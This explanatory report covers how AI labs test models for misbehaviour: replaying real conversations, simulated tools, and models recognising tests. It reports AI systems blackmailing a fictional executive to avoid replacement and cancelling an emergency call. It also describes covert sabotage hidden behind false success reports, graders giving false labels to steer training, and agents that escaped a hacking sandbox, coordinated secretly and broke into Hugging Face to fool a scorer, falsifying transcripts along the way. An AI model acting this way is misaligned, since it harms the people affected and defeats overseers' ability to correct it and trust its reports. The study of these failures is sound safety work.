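| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Stating facts it has reason to think false | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
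| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The replay correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple, which an assumption of no change would have missed. Its worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do a sum while behaving as though it had searched for something. The replay predicted that this would almost disappear, but it tripled, so the forecast was 21 times too low.

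Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues later ran their audit on a replay for that model and concluded that the audit would have revealed the behaviour before release. Calculator hacking was common, and it was the only new kind of misalignment that they knew of in ChatGPT during the period, so its detection is limited evidence that the audit would find rarer kinds.

### Where the errors came from

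To find the cause of the errors, the team used GPT-5.4 to replay its own past conversations. The model and the requests were the same, so apart from chance, any difference from the real rates had to come from the simulation. This sim-to-real gap accounted for most of the largest errors. Without it, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects the gap arose mainly because the simulation ran the model through different software from ChatGPT's, and has since corrected this.

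Changes in what people ask for caused errors too, though smaller ones. Rates often varied more over a single model's months of use than from one model to the next. Replaying only the most recent conversations may therefore improve the forecasts.

By July 2026 OpenAI was using the replay routinely. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for that release, compares simulated rates for the new model with simulated rates for the old one, so errors that affect both equally cancel out. OpenAI used the replay to forecast that forbidden sexual content would rise by 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and that most other harmful content would not change significantly.

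OpenAI acknowledges in the same report that it could not fairly check its forecasts for the previous model, GPT-5.5, because it had changed the simulation too much in the meantime. This is a serious gap, because the method loses its main advantage over other tests if nobody checks its forecasts. OpenAI promises to make such checks a priority.

### Language models that imitate tools

Replaying a chat is fairly safe because the new model produces only text. An agent also runs commands, edits files and sends requests over the network. If an untested agent did this on live systems, it could leak data or delete files, which is the harm the test is meant to forecast.

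ToolEmu, which Ruan and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids this by having a language model imitate the tools. If the agent tells a banking tool to send $500, the language model writes the confirmation or error message that a bank might have returned, and the agent carries on without any bank receiving the request. Testers can therefore try out a dangerous tool without building it.

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) gives a false-positive rate of 31.2% for ToolEmu, which means that about three in ten of the failures found in its simulations were not genuine. The same analysis found that more realistic tests consistently show more unsafe behaviour than less realistic ones for similar risks, so a crude simulation can also miss real dangers.

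Simulating a tool well requires evidence of how the real tool behaves. *MCP-Persona* (2026) compared simulated tools built only from documentation with ones built from observations of the real tools. The tools built only from documentation returned generic error messages, and using observations roughly tripled the similarity to real responses. Long tasks are even harder to simulate, because the simulator must track every file the agent renamed or deleted. *EnvSimBench* (2026) cites earlier work in which language models became less accurate at predicting what a program would do as the number of linked changes grew.

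### Replaying 120,000 coding sessions

OpenAI combined tool imitation with replay. Williams and colleagues took about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used Codex, the company's coding agent, with GPT-5.4. They had the newer GPT-5.5 take over for the last turn, which could involve many commands, while GPT-5.4 imitated the tools. They gave the imitator four aids:

- **The original session.** A command that the old agent had also used could get the same answer, including errors such as a service being down.
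- **The code as it stood at the time.** The imitator could run commands on a copy in an isolated container, as long as they needed nothing from outside. This part was a small staged environment inside the simulation.
- **A database of past tool calls and responses.** It showed what a given tool's answers usually looked like.
- **Read-only access to network services.** The imitator could look things up but not change them.

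To measure realism, OpenAI showed GPT-5.4 two versions of the last turn, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick out the real one. Without the aids, it chose the simulated version 11.6% of the time. With all four aids, it did so 49.5% of the time. Random guessing would give 50%, so with the aids GPT-5.4 could barely tell the two versions apart.

When OpenAI repeated the test for GPT-5.6 with that model as the judge, the simulated version won 42% of the time. The drop may be because the new judge noticed more, but the sessions and the agent had also changed.

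A tool response can also look authentic and still be wrong, which is why *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) treats a simulated environment's fidelity separately from its correctness. If a simulated server accepts a password that the real one would have rejected, the agent may go on to do something it could not have done in reality. Comparing simulated and real misbehaviour rates therefore gives better evidence than the realism score. When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.4's sessions with GPT-5.4, the two rates matched "just about, within error bars".

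Williams and colleagues concede that the original session helps less when the new agent takes a very different path. This is a significant weakness for safety testing, because testers most need to observe an agent that tries something no earlier agent tried.

### Forecasts for newer agents

OpenAI forecast slightly more misaligned behaviour in coding for GPT-5.5 than for GPT-5.4. Nearly all of it was minor, and the rate of serious cases was 0.01% for both models.

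For GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the next family, the replay predicted a rise in serious cases. OpenAI defines these as actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. Monitoring found a rise of similar size when employees began using the model. In one case, a user had allowed Sol to delete three virtual machines. Sol could not find them, so it deleted three others without asking, which may have destroyed unsaved work.

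This is the best evidence so far that the method works for agents, but it was not a pure forecast. Some of the replayed sessions came from employees using an earlier version of Sol, so they already reflected how people worked with it.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) gives a more reassuring result for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol. But OpenAI also found that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its written reasoning. The graders judged Sol's misbehaviour from that reasoning. If they judged Astra's the same way, some of the drop may be due to misbehaviour they missed.

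### Whether the model recognises the replay

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use, so the replay is more useful if it resembles real use. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete conversations and asked whether each came from real use or an evaluation.

| Source of the conversations | Classed as an evaluation | Model's reasoning referred to oversight or grading |
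|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.12% |
| Replay | 5.1% | 0.08% |
| Ordinary evaluations, by group | 98.9% to 100% | 0.8% to 76% |

Ordinary evaluations were easy to recognise from their format, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in solution.py. Many of the real conversations that GPT-5.2 mistook for tests came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

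These results are encouraging, but they come from chats, which require little or no simulation of tools. GPT-5.2 was also asked to distinguish real use from evaluations in general, not to look for signs of a replay. OpenAI removes names and other identifying details before it replays a conversation, and it suspected that this caused false alarms about invented facts in its tests of GPT-5.5. If the removal leaves visible traces, a later model could learn to recognise them.

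### Failures too rare to appear

Replay can find only failures that occur in the sample. Suppose a new model does something catastrophic once in 10 million conversations and OpenAI replays one million. The probability that the failure appears at least once is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 1 − e^(−0.1) ≈ 9.5%

The replay would therefore contain no instance of the failure more than nine times out of ten. Yet the same failure would occur about ten times a day in a service that handled 100 million conversations a day.

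By the rule of three, a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once requires 30 million conversations. Even then, one case might not be enough to identify a new kind of misbehaviour. Williams and colleagues assumed when planning their audit that it would reliably catch a behaviour that appeared at least ten times in the sample. A 95% chance of at least ten appearances requires about 157 million conversations. OpenAI does not expect its present method to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages, and it still uses hostile prompts and human attackers to look for those behaviours.

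Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the conversations that are likely to go wrong, then correcting the estimate for the oversampling. This is importance sampling, which the Michigan group used for traffic.

### Requests that nobody has made yet

People mostly ask a model for things they think it can do, so if the old model could work alone for ten minutes and the new one can work for two days, the old conversations contain no two-day tasks. Williams and colleagues warn that their results are not evidence that the forecasts would stay accurate if models' abilities changed suddenly.

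OpenAI paused internal use of a model built for long tasks after several incidents. It then developed tests from the failures it had seen, and concluded that evaluations should match the length and variety of real sessions. Sheahan (2026) argues in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* that some unknown failures inevitably appear only once a model is exposed to the full range of real use.

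Employees can supply some of the missing conversations by using an early version first, as they did with GPT-5.6 Sol. This gradual exposure carries some of the risk the simulation was meant to avoid. Employees also use an agent differently from the public, and OpenAI cautions against treating the internal results as a direct measure of safety outside the company.

### Replays by outsiders

Outside researchers cannot see OpenAI's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues tested whether a public collection could replace them. WildChat contains a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, which people agreed to share in return for free access to older OpenAI models. The team replayed 100,000 of them with each of three newer models and compared the rates of behaviour they found with the real rates in ChatGPT.

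Forecasts based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private conversations. They also correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of cases, where guessing would give 50%. That is useful for a rough comparison but too unreliable to support a decision about release. Outsiders also usually cannot read a model's full reasoning. When the graders worked without it, the average error for the misalignment categories rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though this difference could be due to chance.

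In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) found that forecasting errors for six categories of agent-related behaviour, including lying about tools and misrepresenting finished work, were about 37 times as large as for the other categories. About two-thirds of the conversations they used had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting.

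Public conversations allow comparisons between companies. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four companies reply to 10,000 WildChat prompts, and asked GPT-5.4 to flag any misaligned reply. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for provoking serious misbehaviour in invented conversations. Ranking these models by flagged replies gave almost the same order as ranking them by Petri score. Ordinary chats may therefore reveal something about serious risks, but Sheahan and Carroll also consider the possibility that both methods mainly measure general quality, such as how often a model makes things up.

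The researchers acknowledge that an OpenAI model acting as judge might favour OpenAI's models. Replacing the judge with o3 hardly changed the ranking, but o3 is also an OpenAI model, so a judge from another company would have been a better check.

Sheahan and Carroll want AI companies to help create public collections of agent sessions and check them against private data. People may be less willing to share these sessions than chats, because a coding session can contain an employer's code and passwords.

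## Staged temptations and models that recognise a test

OpenAI's replay can only repeat situations that users have already created, and few users tell an agent that they are about to shut it down. To study how an agent reacts to this news, researchers have to invent the situation. Anthropic did so in experiments published in June 2025 on agentic misalignment, its term for agents deliberately harming the organisation they work for to avoid replacement or protect their goals.

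### Blackmail in a fictional company

Each model worked as an email agent at an invented company and had a mission to promote American industrial competitiveness. The emails revealed that the company was adopting a global outlook, that an executive called Kyle was about to replace the model, and that Kyle was having an affair. The model could send emails, so it could threaten to expose the affair unless Kyle stopped the replacement. The researchers did not instruct it to blackmail anyone, but they discouraged milder responses. According to *Good Models, Bad Choices*, they told the models that the company's decision-makers were unavailable and would not change their minds.

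A run counted as blackmail only if a second model judged it to be an attempt and a text search found both threatening words and the right email address. All 16 models, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other developers, used blackmail in at least some runs. When the researchers removed the threats to the models and their goals, the models behaved harmlessly, with one exception.

The table gives rates for five models, based on 100 runs each, which Willison's *Agentic Misalignment* reproduces from the study. The last column comes from a more extreme scene in which Kyle was trapped in a server room without enough oxygen and the model could cancel the automatic call to emergency services.

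| Model | Blackmailed Kyle | Cancelled the emergency call |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 90% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 54% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 94% |

A hundred runs put the rate for Opus 4 between about 90% and 98%, but only for this one set of emails. Like repeated runs of a single simulated junction, they show little about how the model would behave in other situations.

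In a variant of the blackmail scene, the researchers told Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test. According to La Salle Falconer's *We taught AI to win at all costs* (2025), it blackmailed Kyle in 55% of the runs in which it concluded that the scene was real and 6.5% of those in which it concluded that it was a test. It called the scene a test in about 65% of runs and real in about 21%. Even if it had blackmailed Kyle in all the remaining runs, the overall rate would have been only about 30%, compared with 96% in the main experiment. Unless the variant differed in some other way, telling the model to consider whether it was in a test was enough to change its behaviour.

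### Contrived scenes

The researchers deliberately searched for this behaviour. Aengus Lynch, who led the work, wrote that the blackmail appeared in Claude after "iterating hundreds of prompts", in a post quoted in *Was Anthropics case study where agents used blackmail to avoid shutdown debunked?* The same prompts then produced blackmail in the other companies' models.

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, criticise this kind of research in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025). They compare it to attempts in the 1970s to teach apes sign language, which collapsed after one researcher, Herb Terrace, studied the recordings and found that trainers had been unknowingly prompting the signs. They argue that the blackmail scene shows that models can produce harmful behaviour but is little evidence of how often they would do so in a less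 contrived setting. They also ask for better controls, such as checking whether a model that wavers when its instructions conflict over whether to shut down also wavers when they conflict over which dessert to recommend.

The emails in the blackmail experiment were also unlike a real inbox, because nearly all of them pointed towards blackmail. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) contrasts the short, pointed descriptions in many safety tests with what an office agent would receive, where news of its replacement might be buried among lunch plans and a fire safety policy. The paper mainly criticises tests that only ask a model what it would do, a fault the blackmail experiment avoids because the model could send the email. Anthropic's researchers acknowledged that their emails were unrealistic, and Willison quotes their worry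 about a "Chekhov's gun" effect, in which a model uses the affair because a story would not mention it without a reason.

Anthropic's researchers reply that they wanted to show that failures such as blackmail can occur despite training meant to prevent them, not to estimate how often they occur. They acknowledged that they had "forced models into binary choices between failure and harm" (Nolan, 2025, *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*) and that they knew of no such case in real use. They also argue that a model should refuse to blackmail people even when it thinks the scene is fictional, since nobody can guarantee that it will always tell fiction from reality.

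This is a good defence of the experiment, but it doesn't support reading 96% as a forecast. The search for a working prompt resembles adaptive stress testing of cars, which finds ways to crash but doesn't measure how often they occur. Nobody knows how often agents meet a comparable situation, which we would need to know to turn the result into a rate.

An incident in 2026 made the general worry more plausible. A volunteer maintainer of a software library rejected a contribution from an autonomous agent, and the agent published a personal attack on him to make him reverse the decision. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, call this a real-world warning sign. A single case cannot establish a rate either, but it shows an agent putting pressure on a person who stood in its way, in a situation no researcher had staged.

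### How recognition spoils a test

If a model behaves differently once it recognises a test, the result describes tests and not real use. Let r be the share of test runs in which the model recognises the test, a its rate of misconduct in those runs, and b its rate in the others. The measured rate is then

r·a + (1 − r)·b

Suppose a model recognises 90% of tests and always behaves well in those, but misbehaves in 10% of the rest. Testers would measure a misconduct rate of 1%. In real use, where there are no tests to recognise, the same temptation would lead to misconduct 10% of the time.

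More runs do not solve this problem. By the rule of three, 3,000 runs without misconduct would normally put an upper limit of 0.1% on the rate of misconduct. If the model recognised 99% of them as tests, only the other 30 show how it behaves when it does not recognise a test, and the limit rises to about 10%. Testers usually do not know what share of runs the model recognised. They can count the runs in which it writes that it may be in a test, but it may recognise others without mentioning it.

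A test can also overstate the danger, because a model that takes the scene for fiction may play the villain. Recognising the test may even lead an agent to act on the evaluation itself, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026.

### Volkswagen's diesel cars

The same problem arose earlier in car testing, in a form that investigators could analyse. American regulators tested new cars on rollers in a laboratory, following a fixed sequence of speeds. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, commissioned engineers at West Virginia University to measure the exhaust of three diesel cars on ordinary roads. The engineers carried portable gas analysers in the cars, connected them to the exhaust pipes, and published the measurements in May 2014.

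A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides on the road, depending on the route, and a Volkswagen Passat emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. Both had met the limit in laboratory tests on rollers. The third car, a BMW, stayed near or below the limit on most routes, so the measuring equipment did not cause the high readings.

The engineers did not know what caused the gap. For more than a year, California's regulator pressed Volkswagen to explain it, and in September 2015 the company admitted that it had installed software to detect the test. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency, the software used signs such as the position of the steering wheel, which hardly moves when a car is on rollers, along with speed, running time and air pressure. The emission controls worked fully when these signs matched the laboratory cycle, so the cars would have kept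 passing however many times the same kind of test was repeated.

Volkswagen's engineers wrote code to detect tests, so investigators could look for it and hold people responsible. Language models can acquire this ability in training without anyone intending it, and developers cannot simply find and delete it because no line of code contains it. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) found that models trained to be more sycophantic, or more inclined to give people what they seem to want, also became better at detecting signs of a test. This makes sense because both require working out what the person behind a prompt expects.

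Portable measurement is also harder to apply to agents. A diesel car emits nitrogen oxides on every mile, and measuring them adds no danger. But an agent rarely gets a chance to blackmail anyone, and if testers wait for it to happen in real use, the victim will be a real person. The closest equivalent is monitoring real use, as OpenAI does to check its forecasts, and this works best for misconduct that is frequent and not too serious.

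### Does awareness change behaviour?

The contrast between 55% and 6.5% for Claude Opus 4 does not prove that suspicion prevented blackmail. The runs were grouped by whether the model itself judged that it was being tested, and some other feature of its reasoning may have led it both to suspect a test and to refuse. Researchers therefore try to change a model's awareness of being tested and measure the effect on its behaviour. In 2025 Schoen and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, reported causal evidence that OpenAI models were less likely to take forbidden actions covertly when they were aware of a test, and more likely to when they were not.

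Others alter the model's internal activity directly. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, h. Researchers compare these numbers for text that looks like a test and text that looks like real use, and derive a direction v that separates the two. While the model runs, they change the numbers to

h + λv

where λ sets the strength. A positive λ pushes the model towards treating the situation as a test, and a negative one pushes it away. This is called steering.

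Suppressing models' awareness that they are being tested has had mixed effects on their behaviour. Anthropic's September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reports that suppressing signs of this awareness increased misconduct in some tests. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites work by Abdelnabi and Salem in which steering changed how readily models complied with harmful requests. But *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found no increase in self-preserving answers when awareness was suppressed in two models. In one of them, Qwen3-30B-Thinking, the rate of such answers fell from 33.2% to 22.4% or 27.0%, depending on the direction of steering. Because the rate fell in both cases, the result suggests that steering disturbed something besides awareness, which makes any single steering result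 hard to interpret.

Signs that a model recognises a test are also uncertain. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) relays a warning that tools for detecting this awareness in a model's internal activity may instead respond to the format of the prompt. For example, a tool trained to separate exam questions from chats may detect only the difference in format.

Telling a model that the situation is real is simpler, but stronger models often do not believe it. In *VirtualCrime* (2026), researchers told models that a user was carrying out their criminal plans in the real world. DeepSeek-R1 rated the strongest version of this claim credible in 94.5% of runs, while GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two Claude models almost never did. Yet when the researchers combined the claim with a statement about the model's responsibility, Claude Sonnet 4.5's refusal rate rose from 4.5% to 73.2%. A model's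 stated beliefs can therefore be a poor guide to what affects its behaviour.

The wording of the instructions also matters. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model trained to produce a marker when it detects a test but doesn't say so. Telling the model in its instructions that the scene was not an evaluation almost eliminated the marker. Telling it that it was in deployment had much less effect, perhaps because a deployed model can still be under evaluation. Both statements would be lies in a test, so a model that learns how testers write may come to distrust such statements.

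*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) used the blackmail scene again, with a Qwen model trained to accept facts stated in its instructions. Telling the model that the mailbox was a real corporate account did not clearly change the blackmail rate. However, the model voiced suspicion in only 5 of 120 runs without the statement and 3 of 120 with it, so there was little suspicion to remove and the experiment could hardly detect an effect.

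This evidence makes it likely that awareness of being tested improves the behaviour of some models in some tests, but testers cannot use it to calculate how much to correct a score. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* recounts a case, disclosed by Anthropic in 2026, in which an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

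### More realistic scenes

Testers can also try to make their scenes harder to recognise as tests. After Anthropic published the blackmail experiment, a critic rewrote the emails so that the staff behaved more professionally and the replacement looked like an ordinary change of supplier. Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in only one of 30 runs, but it still tried to obstruct the change in about half of them. The critic then deleted an instruction to consider what the situation implied for the model's goals, and the model did not resist in any of ten further runs. Deleting the same line from the original scene did not stop the blackmail. These trials were small and informal, but they show how much a rate can depend on details of the scene that the headline figure leaves out.

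The UK AI Security Institute built a more elaborate setting, in which Claude models worked as research assistants inside a simulated Anthropic. According to *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test less often than Sonnet 4.5 but more often than the older Opus 4.1. Models that raised the possibility often went on to reason as if the work were real. GPT-5 never mentioned a test, but the institute could not read its reasoning, so this is weak evidence that it did not suspect one.

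Lynch and colleagues put newer models into simulated workplaces with files, chat histories and long-running tasks. In one, the model was the main research agent on an AI project and had objected to an experiment that its manager then approved. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs, 11 times covertly. In one run, it replaced the experiment's data with zeros, reported that the run had succeeded, and admitted the change only when asked directly. Kimi K2.6 interfered covertly once in 20 runs, and the other ten models never did. Finding no covert interference in 20 runs is still compatible with a covert sabotage rate of up to 14% for any one of those ten.

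Even in these scenes, Gemini wrote in 12 of the 20 runs that it might be in a test. It covertly sabotaged the experiment in 7 of those 12 runs, compared with 4 of the 8 in which it voiced no suspicion. If anything, this is the reverse of the pattern for Claude Opus 4, but the numbers are far too small to show a difference. Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking models by these rates, because they developed the scene mainly against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5.

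Another of their experiments comes closer to the controls that Summerfield and colleagues asked for. AI companies use models to grade other models' behaviour, so the task was plausible. The grader read a transcript in which a model had refused an order on ethical grounds, and had to label whether it had followed the order. The correct answer was always no. The researchers changed only what they said about the use of the label:

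| Stated use of the labels | Wrong labels from Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|
| Training will discourage behaviour labelled as disobedient | 85.6% |
| No use stated | 27.8% |
| Training will discourage behaviour labelled as obedient | 16.7% |

The grader gave false labels far more often when it was told that true ones would train future models not to refuse. The transcripts were identical in all three conditions, so the difference comes from the stated consequence. A stricter definition of obedience cut the wrong labels in the first condition to 6.7%, though the model then often declined to choose a label. This design does not rule out that the grader suspected a test, and one Claude grader called the task an attempt to manipulate its training. But it does isolate a cause, which was not possible from the original blackmail rates alone.

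### Training on the test

When a test reveals a fault, the developer's quickest way to remove it is to train the model on similar cases. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried this at Anthropic and checked whether the improvement extended beyond the test. They used older models whose original training predated the publication of the blackmail scene, so the scene could not have been in that training data.

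The researchers first generated thousands of scenes in which an AI could use unethical means to achieve a goal it strongly held, and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on responses that resisted the temptation. They then measured its misconduct in three staged scenes involving blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. A token, the unit of training text in the table, is a short word or part of a word.

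| Additional training | Amount of text | Misconduct in the staged scenes |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Resisting similar temptations | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with ethical reasoning in the responses | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, on a larger scale | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advising people who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The last two rows are equally good when judged by the staged scenes alone. Kutasov and colleagues also ran an automated audit, which looks for many kinds of misconduct in conversations unlike these scenes. Training on the staged temptations did not reduce misconduct in the audit. The advice training produced the best overall audit result, although in its examples a person faced the dilemma and the model only gave advice.

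The quality of the reasons mattered a great deal. Before training, Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of the values it wants Claude to have. Without that step, the misconduct rate was 19%, hardly better than with no additional training. In other experiments, training models on documents about the constitution and stories of AIs behaving well cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that two models given identical later training could end up with different values, depending on which statement of principles they had been trained on first.

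Kutasov and colleagues think the blackmail arose because Claude's safety training had consisted mostly of chats without tools. The model continued the unfamiliar kind of scene like a dramatic story, drawing on fiction about AIs. In a related scene, it misbehaved more when the AI in the scene had a name other than Claude. This partly supports the critics who regarded the blackmail as role-play, but it also shows that the role-play was caused by something in training that Anthropic could correct.

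Training a model on the test is risky because it lowers the score faster than it lowers the danger. The score was useful only as a proxy for misconduct in general, and this training makes it a worse proxy. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such scenes but did not train Claude Opus 4.5 on them. Both models blackmailed almost nobody in the test, so a regulator who looked only at the blackmail rate would have judged them about equally safe. However, in situations far from its training, Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5.

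Opus 4.5 scored 0% on the staged scenes, but Kutasov and colleagues say that their audits cannot rule out other situations in which it would do serious harm. Anthropic has kept such scenes out of the training of its released models, except Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, so that the scenes can still serve as an independent check. This protection is incomplete because the blackmail scene has been public since 2025, and newer models may have been trained on descriptions of it.

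## Cyber evaluations and the July 2026 break-in

Anthropic's blackmail test could not hurt anyone because Kyle and his company were fictional. Hacking is harder to stage because a language model imitating a server, as in OpenAI's replay, can only invent security flaws. Testers therefore let the agent attack real software and rely on isolation to protect everyone else. In July 2026 that isolation failed at OpenAI, and agents taking a hacking test broke into another company's systems.

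### Practice networks and sandboxes

The simplest hacking tests give an agent one flawed program and hide a piece of data, called a flag, behind the flaw. The agent passes if it retrieves the flag. ExploitGym, the evaluation OpenAI was running in July, consists of tasks like this. A test on a practice network, or cyber range, is closer to a real attack. The network reproduces a company's computers, accounts and defences, and the agent must move from machine to machine to reach a stated goal.

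The agent runs in a sandbox, a closed computing environment that should prevent its actions from affecting anything outside. According to OpenAI's technical report, each run had its own container, and OpenAI controlled the container's network connections from outside it. Agents got extra software from an internal package service so that they did not have to contact public websites. The controls were also supposed to let staff trace what each agent did on the network.

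A released model refuses many hacking requests, and separate classifiers block others. These protections could make a very capable model look harmless, so testers remove them to find out what the model can do at its most dangerous. Hacking tests therefore depend on the sandbox more than most tests do.

### The UK AI Security Institute's hardest network

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a practice network that imitates a small, weakly defended company. It succeeded in three of ten attempts, and a later version succeeded in six, according to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which built the network, then made harder ones. On 1 December, AISI announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models had beaten the hardest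 one.

Zero Energy imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. The models started on an attacking machine with no passwords for the company's systems. AISI told them only to gain administrative control of the Windows computers in the research division. AISI had not planted a route for them to find, so nobody knew beforehand whether an attack could succeed.

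The table combines times and costs from Zorz with the run counts in EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run.

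Twelve runs are enough to show that a model is dangerous, though they would be far too few to show that a surgical robot is safe. By the calculation used for the eight gallbladders, 12 successes out of 12 imply a true success rate of about 78% or higher. Failures are much weaker evidence that a model is safe. If GPT-5.6 Sol also had 12 attempts and failed them all, its true success rate could still be as high as 22%, and better tools or a larger budget might raise it further.

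AISI had expected the network to hold "for a lot longer", according to Shanklin (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. (Five hours is well below the median, so it presumably refers to an unusually fast run.)

### What the conditions mean for real targets

AISI disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the result reflects what someone could do after stealing a model or defeating its safeguards. It is a poor guide to what an ordinary user can do.

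The network also had no active defenders. Security software ran on the machines, but no person or AI system responded to its alerts. A typical attack took 15 to 43 hours, so a well-staffed security team would have had time to notice it. There is some evidence that active defenders would make a difference. In Irregular's outside evaluation, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 52% on evasion challenges, barely above GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%, although it was better at finding and exploiting flaws. Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not break into fully hardened targets.

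A mistake in a router's configuration let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. The runs are therefore good evidence of what the models can do once they have that access, but not that they could have gained it by the intended route. AISI had also turned off one Windows protection that worked badly on virtual machines, and the software lacked recent security updates.

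Other differences probably made the test harder than a real attack. Zero Energy had no employees who might open a malicious attachment and no forgotten old servers. It also had no cloud services, which most organisations now use and which could help attackers or defenders. Given these conditions, the test does not show that the models can break into any company at will, but a company without round-the-clock monitoring still has reason to worry. In the title of its response, the NCSC called the result a "major step change".

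### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. The agents that attacked it in July used two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The research model did most of the damage. OpenAI's technical report gives this sequence:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8–26 May | Agents in training runs begin leaving each other notes on the package service, and some reach the internet. An internal team notices. |
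| 26 June | Agents in an ExploitGym run take administrative control of the package service. |
| 27 June | Responders trace a security alert to the evaluation. On-call staff advise that it does not have to stop. |
| 4–5 July | The service breaks down under the agents' activity. OpenAI takes it offline and starts closing the routes it has found. |
| 7 July | Cyber evaluations resume. |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board and reach the internet again. |
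| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's live systems. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has had a break-in. |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to check whether the break-in affected OpenAI's data. |
| 19–20 July | An alert about OpenAI's own network leads staff to the connection with Hugging Face, and they stop the evaluation. |

Hugging Face had stopped the intrusion by itself, days before OpenAI realised that its own test was responsible, according to KQED.

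METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the main source on the scale of the break-in. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to be unable to contact one another. About 1,200 of them found the message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 took part in the attack. One agent sent out hundreds of assignments, and agents that accepted them often passed parts on to others.

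### Why the agents attacked

The agents that started looking for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks. ExploitGym's developers had unknowingly included some flaws that nobody could exploit in the required way. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would check how they obtained the flag. They therefore looked for ways to deceive or tamper with the scorer, and METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

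As far as METR could establish, OpenAI had not implemented the grading check that led to the break-in at a company unconnected with the test. The agents could have submitted the flags and passed without leaving the sandbox.

Early accounts, such as The Decoder's, described the motive more simply, as theft of the answers. METR's explanation deserves more weight because the investigators read the agents' reasoning, where some agents acknowledged that the attack was outside their assigned task and joined it anyway. But three people had only six days at OpenAI to examine about 1,300 very long transcripts, and they left much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Their main work covered only 7 to 13 July, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published text. The agents under investigation had also falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts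 that METR evaluated, apparently to mislead the scorer.

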